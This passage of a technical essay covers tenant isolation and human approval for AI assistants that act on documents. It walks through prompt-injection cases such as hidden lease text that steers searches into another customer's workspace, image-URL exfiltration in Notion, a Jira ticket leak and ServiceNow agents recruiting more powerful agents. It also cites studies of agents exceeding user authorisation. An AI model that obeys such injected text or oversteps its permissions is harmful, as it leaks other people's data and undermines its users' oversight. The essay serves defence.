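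### Can a backend trust an internal caller?

A developer of the contract service might argue that the backend is safe without checking the workspace again, because the orchestration layer is internal. Nobody can reach the backend from the internet, and the orchestration layer signs each request, so the backend can verify where the request came from and that nobody altered it on the way.

Trusting the workspace identifier is reasonable for much ordinary software. When an Alder employee uploads a lease, the web application copies the workspace identifier from the employee's session, and nothing the employee types can change it. If the backend can verify that the web application sent the request, the identifier is likely to be right, though it is only as reliable as the web application's code.

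The argument fails for a tool call because the model wrote the identifier after reading the landlord's lease. The orchestration layer signs the request for "birch", and the signature is valid. It proves which program sent the request and that the value has not changed since then, but it does not show that the landlord chose the value.

A signature can protect the workspace identifier if the web application adds it before the model handles the identifier. MITRE recommends signing the values that identify records so that a server can detect tampering. If the web application signed "alder" together with the job's number at upload, the model could still write "birch", but it couldn't produce a matching signature. If the orchestration layer signs the finished tool call instead, the signature will be valid even when the model has written the wrong identifier.

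Microsoft's Entra flaw shows both parts of the mistake. The signature on the actor token was genuine, but it didn't cover the tenant in the outer token. Actor tokens were also meant for internal use, yet the researcher could get one from an ordinary test tenant.

The developer's better argument is that the orchestration layer can compare every tool call with the job's workspace before signing. This can work only if nobody forgets the check, and Grackle's developers got it right in one tool and wrong in two others in the same file.

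If the developers move the check into the backend, the backend still needs the job's real workspace, and under the shared service account only the orchestration layer can supply it. Code in that layer could send the workspace in a separate field that the model never writes. The landlord controls only the text of a lease and so could not change that field. An attacker who had taken over the orchestration layer could forge it, and then only a credential limited to Alder would help.

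## Taking the tenant from a credential instead of the model

The landlord's attack works because the backend receives a credential that opens every workspace, together with a workspace identifier that the model wrote. Developers can stop letting the model supply the identifier, limit the credential to one tenant, or do both.

### One malicious call in four designs

Suppose that, during a job for Alder, the landlord's lease has caused the model to write a search for warehouse rents in the workspace "birch". Whether the search reaches that workspace depends on the system's design.

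If the backend trusts the parameter, as the contract service's backend does now, it searches Birch's contracts and returns Birch's rent.

In a safer design, the backend compares the parameter with the tenant in the caller's token. In the chat assistant, an Alder employee's token contains "alder", so the backend rejects a call for "birch". But developers have to write the comparison into every function, and Grackle's developers missed two. The background job can't use this check yet, because its service account belongs to no tenant.

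Developers can also delete the workspace parameter from the tool's definition. The model then writes only the query, and code adds the workspace, "alder", from the job. If the model supplies a workspace anyway, the code should reject the call and log it, since ignoring the extra value would hide the attack. Otherwise, the search runs in Alder's workspace and returns Alder's own rents. The service account can still open Birch's workspace, though, so a bug in the code that fills in the value could expose Birch's data.

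Finally, each run can use a credential that is valid only for Alder. Even if the model writes "birch" and the orchestration layer forwards it, the call fails because the credential doesn't grant access to Birch's workspace.

| Design | Result of the search for "birch" | What can still expose Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Backend trusts the parameter | Returns Birch's rent | Any injection that works |
| Backend compares it with the caller's token | Refused | A function without the comparison, or a caller with no tenant |
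| Tool has no workspace parameter | Refused, or runs on Alder's contracts | A bug in the code that adds the workspace, or a record number from Birch |
| Run holds a credential for Alder alone | Refused | A credential issued for the wrong tenant |

A provider should both remove the tenant parameter, so the model can't cause errors by miscopying an identifier, and use a credential limited to one tenant, so a mistake in the orchestration layer can't expose another customer's data.

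### Token exchange step by step

In a chat, the narrow credential can come from the employee's session. But the employee's token was issued for the assistant, and the backend needs one issued for itself. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a standard way to exchange the first token for the second. It extends OAuth, the rules that most web services use to let one program act on a user's behalf in another.

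1. The orchestration layer sends the employee's token to an authorization server, the program that issues tokens. This is the *subject token*, and it identifies the user the request is for.
2. The orchestration layer can add an *actor token*, which identifies the program that will act for the user. It normally also proves its own identity to the authorization server. The standard lets a provider omit that proof, but then anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others.
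3. The request specifies the *audience*, the service that may accept the new token, and the *scope*, the actions the token should permit.
4. The authorization server validates the tokens and checks whether this program may act for this user. If so, it issues a new token.
5. The orchestration layer sends the new token with the search. The backend checks the signature, the expiry time and the audience before it looks at anything else.

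For the Alder employee, the two tokens might compare like this:

| Claim | Employee's token | Exchanged token |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Alder employee | Alder employee |
| Actor | None | Orchestration layer |
| Audience | Assistant | Contract backend |
| Scope | Use the assistant | Read contracts |
| Tenant | alder | alder |
| Lifetime | One hour | One minute |

The provider has to add the tenant row itself, because Jones and colleagues leave most of a token's contents to each deployment and define no claim for a tenant. The audience can't identify the tenant, because Alder and Birch use the same backend, so their tokens have the same audience.

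The standard distinguishes delegation from impersonation. In delegation, the new token identifies both the employee and the orchestration layer, so the backend's log can show that a program made the request for a person. In impersonation, the token identifies only the employee, so the backend can't distinguish the program's requests from the employee's own. Either kind can keep Birch's data out of an Alder job, but delegation makes an incident much easier to investigate.

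A program should also request few scopes and services per token, because a token with two scopes at two services permits all four combinations, including ones the program never needed. The new token is independent of the one it was exchanged for, so cancelling the employee's session doesn't automatically cancel the new token.

The standard is less complete when one agent calls another. Its tokens can list earlier actors, but the backend must ignore them when it decides on access. Two proposals try to fill in the details. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes one consistent way to represent the acting agent across several kinds of token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for validating the whole chain of actors. Both are drafts, so a provider can't yet assume that other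 companies' software will support them.

### Why a connector may not forward its client's token

A developer might skip the exchange and send the employee's original token straight to the backend. The Model Context Protocol forbids this for its servers, the connectors that give an assistant access to tools and data. The protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to reject any token not issued for it and, when calling another service, to use a separate token issued by that service's authorization server. These rules come from the July 2026 revision, which WorkOS (2026), a login software vendor, described as current in September.

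The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains the ban. Suppose the contract service connects to the assistant through one connector, and an outside company runs another for calendars. If connectors forward the tokens they receive, the contract backend has to accept tokens issued for another service. An attacker who breaks into the calendar company could then collect its users' tokens and use them to read those users' contracts. With audience checks, those tokens would work only at the calendar connector.

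Forwarding the token also weakens controls and makes logs less reliable. A client that holds a token the backend accepts can call the backend directly, bypassing any rate limits or request checks in the connector. When the connector forwards the token, the backend may log the request under the wrong program. The protocol's guidance bans forwarding even for a connector that only relays requests, partly because its developers may need to add controls later.

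The ban on forwarding tokens wouldn't stop the landlord by itself, because a backend can receive a token with the right audience and still take the tenant from the tool call. A backend that checked the tenant in the token would refuse to search Birch's contracts even if the token had been forwarded, because an Alder employee's token still contains "alder". The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) also makes authorization optional, so a connector can comply with the protocol without checking tokens at all.

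### Amazon's travel assistant

Amazon offers token exchange as a ready-made service for agents. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026) announced general availability in 14 regions on 30 April. AWS's *Implement on-behalf-of token exchange for multi-tenant agents* demonstrates it with TravelBot, a sample booking assistant with two customers, Acme and Globex.

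A user logs in and receives a token that permits only calls to Amazon's gateway. When the agent calls Acme's booking tool, the gateway has that token exchanged for a new one at an authorization server set up for Acme. The new token keeps the user's identity but has Acme's booking service as its audience. If anyone sends it to Globex's service, the request fails before any application code runs.

In TravelBot, the audience can separate tenants because each customer has its own booking address and authorization server. The contract service could imitate this by giving Alder and Birch separate addresses, even if one program served both.

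But the agent's choice of tool determines the customer. If injected text gets the agent to call Globex's tool for an Acme user, the gateway will request a token with Globex's audience. Okta, the identity company whose software the sample uses, may well issue that token, because it applies its access policy to the program that makes the exchange and doesn't check the user's groups at that point. The token would then pass every audience check.

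The sample would probably still protect Globex, because it stores each booking under both the customer and the user, so a search for the Acme user's bookings at Globex would find nothing. Contracts usually belong to a whole company, so a contract service that copied the design and checked only the token's audience could return all of Globex's contracts. The service should give each user only their own company's tools, and its authorization server should refuse users from other companies.

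The same Okta behaviour affects permissions within a company. A user who is only allowed to read bookings receives a token that also lists permission to write them. AWS's solution adds a claim calculated from the user's groups, and the booking service checks that claim before each write. A developer who relied on the standard scope claim would give every read-only user write access, and no error would alert them to the mistake.

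AWS says that every exchange contacts the customer's authorization server, which adds delay and counts towards that server's rate limit. If the contract service processed 10,000 uploads a day with 12 tool calls each, it would need 120,000 exchanges a day, or 10,000 if each run reused one token. AWS says its service might store tokens for reuse and tells developers to check whether it does.

Reuse requires tokens that last longer, which gives a thief more time to use a stolen one. AWS recommends both the shortest lifetime the application can tolerate and the longest that security allows. The choice matters more than usual in TravelBot because the design has to switch off a protection that ties a token to its original holder's key, so anyone who steals a token can use it until it expires.

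The program that performs the exchange also has its own secret, which AWS calls the most sensitive credential in the system. AWS warns that a thief could use this secret to obtain tokens for any user at every customer the program serves. The exchange also requires a user's token, so the thief may need to steal one of those too. AWS recommends a separate secret for each customer, although its sample appears to use the same secret for both customers.

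### Credentials that the cloud platform restricts

A provider can also have its cloud platform derive the tenant from the signed token without involving agent code. AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* demonstrates this with an assistant shared by sales and finance departments, which stand in for tenants.

At login, the identity provider puts the employee's department into a signed token. The agent sends this token to Amazon's credential service, which verifies it, reads the department from it, and returns credentials that last 15 minutes. The database's access policy allows those credentials to read only records filed under that department. The agent's own account has no access to the database. An injection can make the agent request finance records while acting on behalf of a sales employee, but the platform will deny the request.

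The hospital assistant described earlier still relies on the agent's code to copy the clinic's name correctly into a header. The sales and finance design removes that weak point.

The hospital assistant also has a smaller version of the trusted-parameter mistake. A policy lets small clinics look up patients only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., but it takes the current hour from the tool call, which the agent is supposed to fill in using a clock tool. At midnight, a model that followed injected text or made an error could enter 10 as the hour and get the record. Code outside the model should supply the hour, just as it should supply the clinic.

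Even the stronger design doesn't fully protect document search. Amazon's access policies can't inspect the filter in a search of its document store, so the agent's code has to add the department to that filter. AWS again suggests separate stores where isolation has to be stricter.

The security company Axonius went further and gave each customer a dedicated agent, according to ZenML's *Multi-Tenant AI Agent Deployment with Secure Isolation Using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026). An agent that serves only Alder never needs a credential for Birch. The number of agents then grows with the number of customers. Axonius already ran hundreds of isolated customer environments, so the pattern suited it better than it would suit a provider that keeps everything in one shared store.

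### Row-level security in the database

If customers share a table, the database can apply the tenant condition itself. This is *row-level security*: an administrator attaches a policy to the table, and the database adds the policy's condition to every query. In simplified form, a policy for the contract service would be:

```
policy on contracts:
    a query can read or change a row only if row.tenant = current_tenant
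    a query can save a row only if           row.tenant = current_tenant
    if current_tenant is empty, no row matches
```

The line about saving matters because, without such a rule, a job for Alder could create a row labelled "birch" or relabel one of its own. Before each query, the backend sets the current tenant from the verified credential:

```
begin transaction
    set current_tenant = credential.tenant, for this transaction only
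    run the query
end transaction
```

The database adds the tenant condition to queries, so a developer who forgets it no longer exposes anyone's data. If the developer forgets to set the tenant, queries return no rows, and users soon notice.

Reused connections can cause one failure. Opening a database connection is slow, so a backend keeps a pool of open ones and reuses them across requests. Suppose the developers set the tenant for the whole connection instead of just the transaction. A request for Birch sets it to "birch" and returns the connection to the pool when it finishes. An Alder job then gets the same connection through code that doesn't set the tenant. The tenant is still "birch", so the policy works as designed but lets Alder's job read Birch's contracts.

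This bug is hard to find because it depends on which request last used the connection, so a test with only one customer will always pass. Setting the tenant for a single transaction removes the leftover value, and clearing all settings when a connection returns to the pool adds a second safeguard.

Row-level policies can also fail when the application uses a privileged account. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the policies don't apply to administrators or to any role with a bypass permission. They also don't apply to the table's owner unless the FORCE option is on. Developers often use the same account to create tables and run the application, and without FORCE the policies then do nothing. Background jobs are especially likely to have the bypass permission, because someone once needed them to process every customer's files. The contract service should run its jobs on an ordinary account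 that owns no tables.

Assistants that write their own database queries need further protection. In PostgreSQL, a query can change a setting like current_tenant, so a model with unrestricted database access could choose its own tenant. A talk proposal on the technology conference site Hasgeek combines row-level security with a program that parses each query and rejects forbidden ones before they run. It also limits the agent to a list of approved tables and operations. Alternatively, each tenant can have a separate database account, with a policy based on the account instead of a setting.

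Row-level security covers only the tables that have a policy. If the contract service copies passages into a separate search engine, that engine needs its own tenant filter.

### PAR's analytics agent

PAR Technology, which makes software for more than 300 restaurant businesses, built an agent that turns plain-language questions into database queries. AWS's *Multi-tenant LLM analytics with row-level security* gives the example of two people who ask for last week's total sales. A franchise owner with two restaurants in Chicago should get $84,000, and a manager responsible for 200 restaurants should get $9.2 million.

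PAR's developers first considered telling the model which business to filter for, but rejected this because a model that adds the filter 10,000 times might omit it the next time. Instead, each request contains identifiers for the tenant, the business and the user, and a signature covers all three. The system rejects the request if anyone alters an identifier on the way. Another step checks whether the question matches a metric the system supports.

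Ordinary code then writes the first half of the database query, which selects only the restaurants this user may see and gives the results temporary names. The model receives the column names of these filtered results and writes the second half, which does the analysis. The database runs both halves as one query.

If a user asks for another company's figures, the filtered results don't contain them. But the account that runs the combined query must be able to read the original tables, since the first half depends on them, so a second half that contained the right table name could read them too. PAR argues that the model can't refer to these tables because it has never seen their names. However, someone can guess a name or find it in an error message, and keeping it secret is no more dependable than keeping a workspace identifier secret.

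PAR could close the gap by parsing the model's half of the query and rejecting references to any table other than the filtered results, or by attaching a policy to the original tables. The article describes neither. Despite its title, its example puts the row filter in the query rather than in the database's own policy.

PAR hasn't published figures for delay or cost. One drawback for users is that the agent refuses questions outside its list of metrics and asks for clarification when "total sales" could mean an amount or a count.

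### The record's own tenant

Without a workspace parameter, the model still writes other identifiers, such as record numbers. To avoid PraisonAI's mistake, the backend has to include the credential's tenant in each lookup:

```
record = find in contracts
         where number = call.record_number
           and tenant = credential.tenant
if no record: answer "not found"
```

The backend should return the same response for a record that belongs to Birch as for one that doesn't exist. Otherwise, a caller could find out which record numbers Birch uses.

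Some calls contain several identifiers. If a tool attaches a document to a lease, checking the lease alone would let the model attach Birch's document to Alder's lease. Row-level security can apply the tenant condition to both lookups automatically if both tables have a policy.

The same check applies to unfinished work. The Model Context Protocol keeps no sessions, so a server that needs to remember a draft between calls returns an identifier for it, called a handle. The model sends the handle back as an ordinary argument, and anyone who obtains it could try to open the draft. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends storing each draft under both its handle and the user's identity, and taking that identity from the verified token. If a run for Alder then sends a handle from Birch's run, the server finds no matching draft.

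### A credential for a run with no user

The background assistant has no employee's token to exchange when it starts. It could use one saved at upload, but that token may have expired while the job was queued. Jones and colleagues allow for a longer-lived token when the user is absent. A provider that kept such a token for every uploader would create a large store of valuable credentials, and would have to decide what happens to a job when its uploader leaves the company.

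A better source for the tenant is the document that triggered the run:

1. An Alder employee uploads the lease, and the web application labels it "alder" from the employee's session.
2. The upload creates a job that contains the document's number.
3. A small program, the issuer, looks up the document's owner in the database. It requests a credential for that tenant, with a short lifetime and only the permissions that a summary needs.
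4. The orchestration layer starts the run and attaches the credential to each tool call, outside anything the model reads or writes.
5. The backend takes the tenant from the credential. When the run ends, the orchestration layer discards the credential.

The run then can't read Birch's contracts, and it can write only to Alder's workspace.

AWS's *Implementing tenant isolation using Agents for Amazon Bedrock in a multi-tenant environment* describes a similar arrangement for user questions. A question creates an event, and the function that handles the event generates credentials for the agent that are limited to that user's tenant.

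Some component still needs authority over every tenant, and in this design it is the issuer instead of the program that reads strangers' documents. An attacker who took over the issuer could get a credential for Birch, so it should have the strictest protection in the service. But the issuer reads only a document number and an ownership label. It runs no model and never opens the lease, so the landlord cannot give it instructions.

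Several mistakes can undo this protection. The issuer should look up the owner itself, because anyone who can write to the job queue could put a different tenant in the job. If a lease arrives by email, the tenant should come from the address that received it, such as Alder's own inbox, and never from the message's text or sender. A nightly task that summarises everyone's new files should start a separate run for each customer.

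The worker must also start each run with an empty prompt and no stored conversation. If text from a Birch run remains in memory, the next run for Alder can include it in a summary without making a forbidden request. This is the same problem as with reused connections, except that here the database can't prevent it.

The provider must also decide how much of Alder's data the credential gives access to. If it covers all of Alder's contracts, the summary may include terms that some of its readers aren't allowed to see. If it covers only what the uploader can see, the summary may miss an amendment in a colleague's folder. Narrower access is usually better for a routine summary, because an incomplete summary is easier to correct than a disclosure.

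### Misuse inside Alder

A credential for Alder prevents access to other tenants' data but does not restrict requests within Alder. Text in the landlord's lease can still make the assistant search Alder's other contracts and put the highest rent Alder has ever accepted into the summary. The landlord can then read that figure if Alder has invited them to check the dates in the summary. The lease can also make the assistant propose a false end date. The backend accepts all of these requests because the tenant in the credential, the call and the record is "alder".

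Jones and colleagues recommend narrow scopes and short lifetimes to limit the abuse of delegated rights. For the background job, the issuer could limit the credential to the uploaded lease, its amendments and its own record. A search steered by injected instructions would then find little of value to an attacker. The assistant would also be less useful, because it could no longer warn Alder that the new lease conflicts with an older contract. If a user is allowed into both workspaces, a credential that reflects their rights will still give access to both.

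## Draft writes and human approval

The landlord's lease can make the assistant propose a false end date even when the assistant's credential covers only Alder. Many services therefore save the proposed content and its destination as a draft, which the backend writes to the record only after a person approves it.

A false end date does little harm until the service commits it, because people rely on the record, not the draft. A leak can happen before the commit, as soon as an unauthorized person can read the data.

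### Three ways a draft can leak

Suppose the contract service still uses its original service account, and the landlord's lease has already brought Birch's rent into a draft for Alder.

The draft leaks if the service saves it where people at Alder can read it, and the reviewer may not be the only person with access. A guest such as the landlord may see pending changes on the lease's record. The search index may also pick up the draft, and the chat assistant can then quote it to somebody else. If the reviewer rejects the draft, the developers still have to delete every copy.

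Previewing the draft can also leak Birch's rent. The landlord's text could make the assistant add an image whose web address is on the landlord's server and ends with the rent. When an Alder employee opens the preview, the browser requests the image and the landlord's server logs the address, so the landlord learns the rent without needing access to Alder's workspace.

PromptArmor's *Notion AI* describes this flaw in Notion, a service for shared documents. The researchers hid instructions in a CV, uploaded it, and asked the assistant to update a hiring tracker. The assistant put the tracker's text into an image address and inserted the image into the page. Notion asked the user whether to trust the outside site, but by then it had saved the edit and the browser had requested the image, so salary expectations and notes on candidates reached the researchers' server whatever the user answered.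 According to The Decoder (2025), Notion had introduced approvals for suspicious links after researchers demonstrated another leak in September 2025.

PromptArmor found a similar flaw in Notion's email drafts. It reported the main flaw on 24 December 2025, but HackerOne, which handles such reports for Notion, closed the report as not applicable. Notion fixed the flaw within a day of its publication on 7 January 2026. PromptArmor recommends that Notion block external images in the assistant's output and limit which sites a page can contact.

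Finally, saving a draft may trigger a notification. If the contract service emails the first lines of the proposed change to everyone who follows a record, a landlord who follows the lease sees the amount of Birch's rent. Willison (2026) describes a related flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, whose agents could email the user's own inbox without approval. Displaying such an email could leak data to an attacker through images.

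The service should keep drafts out of search, show them as plain text, and send notifications that contain only a link. It also has to compare tenants before showing a draft to anyone.

### How a write lets data out

A write gives its content to everyone who can read the destination. Let R(x) be the set of people who may read x. If the assistant copies content from a source s to a destination d, it discloses that content to someone new whenever

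$$R(d) \not\subseteq R(s)$$

This is true when Birch's rent enters Alder's summary, and also when the assistant copies an internal Alder note into a comment thread that the landlord can read, even though the note and the thread both belong to Alder.

The support-ticket attack that Cato demonstrated in June 2025 was a leak of the second kind. It targeted Jira Service Management, Atlassian's support-desk product, through the company's newly released Model Context Protocol server. The outsider never had access to that server, but the assistant used a support engineer's permissions to collect internal data and wrote it into the outsider's own ticket.

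A tenant comparison would have allowed this write, because the ticket and the internal data belonged to the same company. To block it, the service would have had to compare who could read each. Willison recommends that the server not post replies an attacker might see, at least without a person's confirmation. Atlassian advises customers who connect assistants to its products to require clear approvals before any action that changes data. Cato suggests blocking or flagging calls that create or edit records, a feature its own product offers.

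Cato also outlines a scenario in which an attacker uses the assistant's write access to break into a company. The attacker files a request from a partner's hijacked account, and hidden instructions in the request make the assistant comment on every open issue. The comments link to a fake documentation page that installs malware. An employee would have little reason to distrust a link in the company's own issue tracker.

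### Agents that recruit other agents

A provider might try to prevent such writes by withholding tools that change records from the assistant that reads outsiders' text. AppOmni, which also found the BodySnatcher flaw, showed in 2025 how this can fail on ServiceNow's platform, where agents can call other agents to help with tasks they can't finish alone.

AppOmni's researcher created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's, and hid instructions in one of that user's tickets. An administrator then asked a harmless agent that categorised tickets to process this one. The agent recruited a more powerful agent, which could read and update records. The second agent copied a restricted ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

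The agents ran with the administrator's permissions rather than those of the person who wrote the ticket. The platform also puts agents that share a chat channel into one team and lets them find each other by default. ServiceNow confirmed that this was intended and clarified its documentation. The researcher Aaron Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options."

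AppOmni recommends separate agent teams for separate tasks. It also recommends supervised mode, in which a user reviews each action, for any tool that changes records or sends email. The contract service's developers therefore have to consider the tools of every agent the summariser can call. If the summariser can't write but can pass its request to an agent that can, the landlord can still cause a write.

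### An approval that covers one exact write

Suppose an Alder employee opens a draft that changes the lease's end date to 31 March. While the employee reads it, another background job replaces the date with 31 May. If the service records only that the employee approved draft 17, it will commit a date that nobody approved. A safer sequence has four steps:

1. When the assistant creates the draft, code compares the tenant of every source the model read with the tenant of the destination. If they differ, the service discards the draft before anyone sees it.
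2. The service shows the employee the source workspace, the destination workspace and the exact content, along with anyone outside Alder who can read the destination.
3. When the employee approves, the service calculates a fingerprint of everything it showed and stores it.
4. Just before the write, the backend recalculates the fingerprint from the values it is about to use, refuses if the two differ, and repeats the tenant and permission checks.

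The information in the second step must come from the stored draft and the records' own labels. Weng (2026) explains in *What You Approve Is What Executes* that coding assistants often write the text of their own approval requests. An attacker who controls the assistant can have it describe a harmless change while it prepares a different one, or push the dangerous part out of view with filler. Weng proposes that a separate program generate the description from the real action, following the principle in digital signatures that signers must see exactly what they sign.

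A dialog can mislead users even if nobody tampers with its text. *GhostApproval*, by the security company Wiz, reports variations of one flaw in all six coding assistants that Wiz tested. A file in a project can be a link to a file elsewhere on the computer, and the dialogs didn't show which file the assistant would actually change. Amazon's assistant wrote to the file before offering an undo button. According to SecurityWeek, Amazon, Google and Cursor have released patches. The contract service's dialog would have a similar flaw if it showed only a record's title, since Alder and Birch may both have a record called "Warehouse lease".

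For the fingerprint, the service can use a hash function, which turns any text into a short value that changes if a single character changes:

$$h = H_k(\text{user},\ \text{sources},\ \text{destination},\ \text{record version},\ \text{content},\ \text{expiry})$$

Here k is a secret key that the orchestration layer doesn't hold, so an assistant under the landlord's influence can't forge an approval. The expiry time prevents someone from using an approval months later, and the backend should accept each approval only once.

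Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, tested a similar design on Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code. Wang's fingerprint covers the person, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry time. Wang replayed 118 recorded runs of ordinary tasks with no attacker. The fingerprint stopped every case where a different agent used an approval, and every constructed case where a different session did.

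The fingerprint hardly helped when the approved action had effects that the action's text didn't mention. In one test, the user approved an exact command to save changes to a project's history, but a script already in the project added another file to the save. This happened in 9 of 20 runs, even though every value in the fingerprint was correct. The contract service would have the same problem if Alder had an automation that copied each updated record to a page shared with the landlord. The provider has to treat the automation's copy as another write and check it too.

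A fingerprint also avoids having to judge whether an earlier approval covers a later action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that makes this judgement in place of the user. The model missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the assistant had exceeded what the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had already consented to.

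Describing an action accurately is harder for a coding assistant than for the contract service. A command can run any program, whereas an update to a lease has a known record, field and new value, all of which the contract service can show. Weng's prototype let through 10.0% of 1,330 known ways to abuse ordinary commands without a warning, yet it marked 87.0% of 28,798 normal commands as impossible to inspect.

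### Changes between the check and the write

Programmers call the problem with the changing end date a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw. A program checks something and acts on the result later, when it may no longer be true. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) looked for this flaw in 66 realistic assistant tasks involving email, banking, travel and chat. In 56 of them, the assistant had to read something and later act as if it hadn't changed.

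Lilienthal and Hong also combined pairs of risky tool calls into single operations, which cut the average gap between the calls from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. Their automatic detector found at most a quarter of the flaws, so removing the gap by design is safer than searching for it. Combining calls doesn't always remove the gap. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes web pages that change after a browser agent chooses a button but before it clicks.

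Human approval makes the gap much longer, since an employee may answer a request the next morning. By then Alder may have invited the landlord to view the record, or the employee may have left the company. The fingerprint won't detect either change unless it includes the list of readers and the employee's current permissions. The backend should therefore check again inside the same database transaction as the write:

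```
begin transaction
    lock the draft, the record and the access rules for both
    refuse if the fingerprint differs from the approved one
    refuse if the approval has expired or someone has used it
    refuse if the user may no longer make this change
    refuse if any source has a different tenant from the record
    refuse if the record has readers whom the user did not see
    write the change and mark the approval as used
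end transaction
```

The locks prevent other programs from changing these values until the transaction ends, but they only work for data in the same database. If the backend has to look up who may read a record in another service, there is still a short period in which those permissions can change before the transaction ends.

### Does a human in the loop stop the attack?

Companies often present human approval as the safeguard that makes an assistant's writes acceptable. They argue that even if the landlord fools the model, a person will notice that something is wrong.

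Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the assistant's permission requests, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier in the year. Most requests are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. To test whether people would refuse a dangerous request, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

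Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the damage. But other researchers have found high approval rates too:

| Study | What reviewers saw | Unwanted requests they approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One dangerous command among ordinary requests | 86.4% |
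| Hossain and colleagues | A short description of the action | 55.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues | The exact tool call | 43.3% |
| Yan | Each action in a simulated day | 40.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues | The user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues | The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% |

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised an assistant that took 18 actions, seven of them outside the user's request. The figure in the table is for the group that approved every action separately.

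Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested 80 people on a problem much like the one with the landlord's lease. In one scenario, a user allows an assistant to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted note makes the assistant copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, so the reviewer can notice the problem only by knowing where the file's contents came from. A draft that adds Birch's rent to Alder's lease record would look just as ordinary.

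Better information more than halved the rate of wrong approvals. The last improvement, from 32.5% to 24.2%, could be due to chance, and reviewers also became slightly less willing to approve legitimate requests. Half of the requests in this study were malicious, so reviewers had more reason to be suspicious than an employee who sees one malicious draft a year. A 24.2% rate is still high, because an attacker who got four drafts in front of reviewers would have at least one approved about 67% of the time (1 − 0.758⁴ ≈ 0.67) if their decisions were independent.

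People are even less likely to notice an attack when they don't expect one. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an assistant that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed, and technical experts did worse than others in some tasks.

Training also wouldn't give reviewers the authority to disclose another tenant's data. If the draft contains Birch's rent, the reviewer, who works for Alder, has no right to approve its disclosure on Birch's behalf and may even want to see the figure.

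### Rare and specific requests

Defenders of human approval can reply that these results come from bad approval systems, and that people decide well when requests are rare and specific. Anthropic's data offer some support, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users evidently read the plans, but they may reject one because they dislike the approach rather than because they see a danger.

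The number of approval requests matters. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that sends its reviewer 500 questions a day has a worse outcome than one that sends five, because every question uses up attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of problems with AI agents. In 80 of them, users had switched to approving everything automatically, and 31 involved requests that didn't explain what the action would do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that both Anthropic and Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core weakness of human approval.

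But fewer requests won't be enough, because even early in a session, Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Each request also has to include something reviewers can judge quickly. Li and colleagues found that warnings work best when they interrupt the task and are easy to verify. "Your landlord will be able to read this comment, which quotes an internal Alder note" is easy to verify, unlike "Approve update to record 4471?", and an Alder employee can answer it better than any program.

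The reply is therefore right about decisions that are the reviewer's to make and depend on what the reviewer knows. An Alder employee can check an end date against the lease, or decide whether the landlord should see a comment. Approval is therefore a useful defence against misuse within Alder, where tenant checks don't help, but a poor one against leaks between tenants, where code can decide without error if the labels are right.

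### Writes that code should refuse

The service can keep requests rare by asking only when the answer could reasonably be yes. For a background job that serves Alder alone, its rules might be:

| Proposed write | Response |
|---|---|
| Summary whose readers can already open every source | Commit |
| New end date for the lease | Ask, and show the old date, the new date and the clause |
| Comment that the landlord can read, based on internal notes | Ask, and name the landlord as a reader |
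| Content from Birch in any Alder record | Refuse |
| Any content in a workspace other than Alder's | Refuse |
| Change to a record's tenant label | Refuse |
| Invitation to a new guest, or a change to someone's permissions | Refuse |
| Draft with a source that the service can't identify | Refuse |
| Commit that doesn't match its approval | Refuse, and request a new approval |

The service should log these refusals and alert an engineer. It should not offer the user a button to continue. Some companies already have such limits. Claude Code's automated check never approves sending secrets to an outside service, so a user who wants to send them has to leave the mode that uses this check or run the command by hand. OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, asks for confirmation before some actions and declines some high-risk tasks, according to the *Singapore Consensus*.

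Hossain and colleagues suggest sending a draft of unknown origin to a reviewer, with the missing information clearly marked. This is sensible within one company, but the contract service's reviewer at Alder couldn't identify the source either, and might see Birch's data while trying.

Refusals block some legitimate work. When Hossain and colleagues added a program that blocked forbidden and uncertain actions, the number of attacks in which one small model carried out a forbidden action fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, and for another it fell from 58 to 7. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. The tenant rules in the table should block less of the contract service's legitimate work, because a job for Alder never needs Birch's data.

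The provider should set these refusals rather than leave them to customers. Yan let one group of participants write their own rules for types of action, such as spending money or sending information, and choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The assistant then carried out 148 actions that went beyond the user's request, and participants had personally approved 133 of them.

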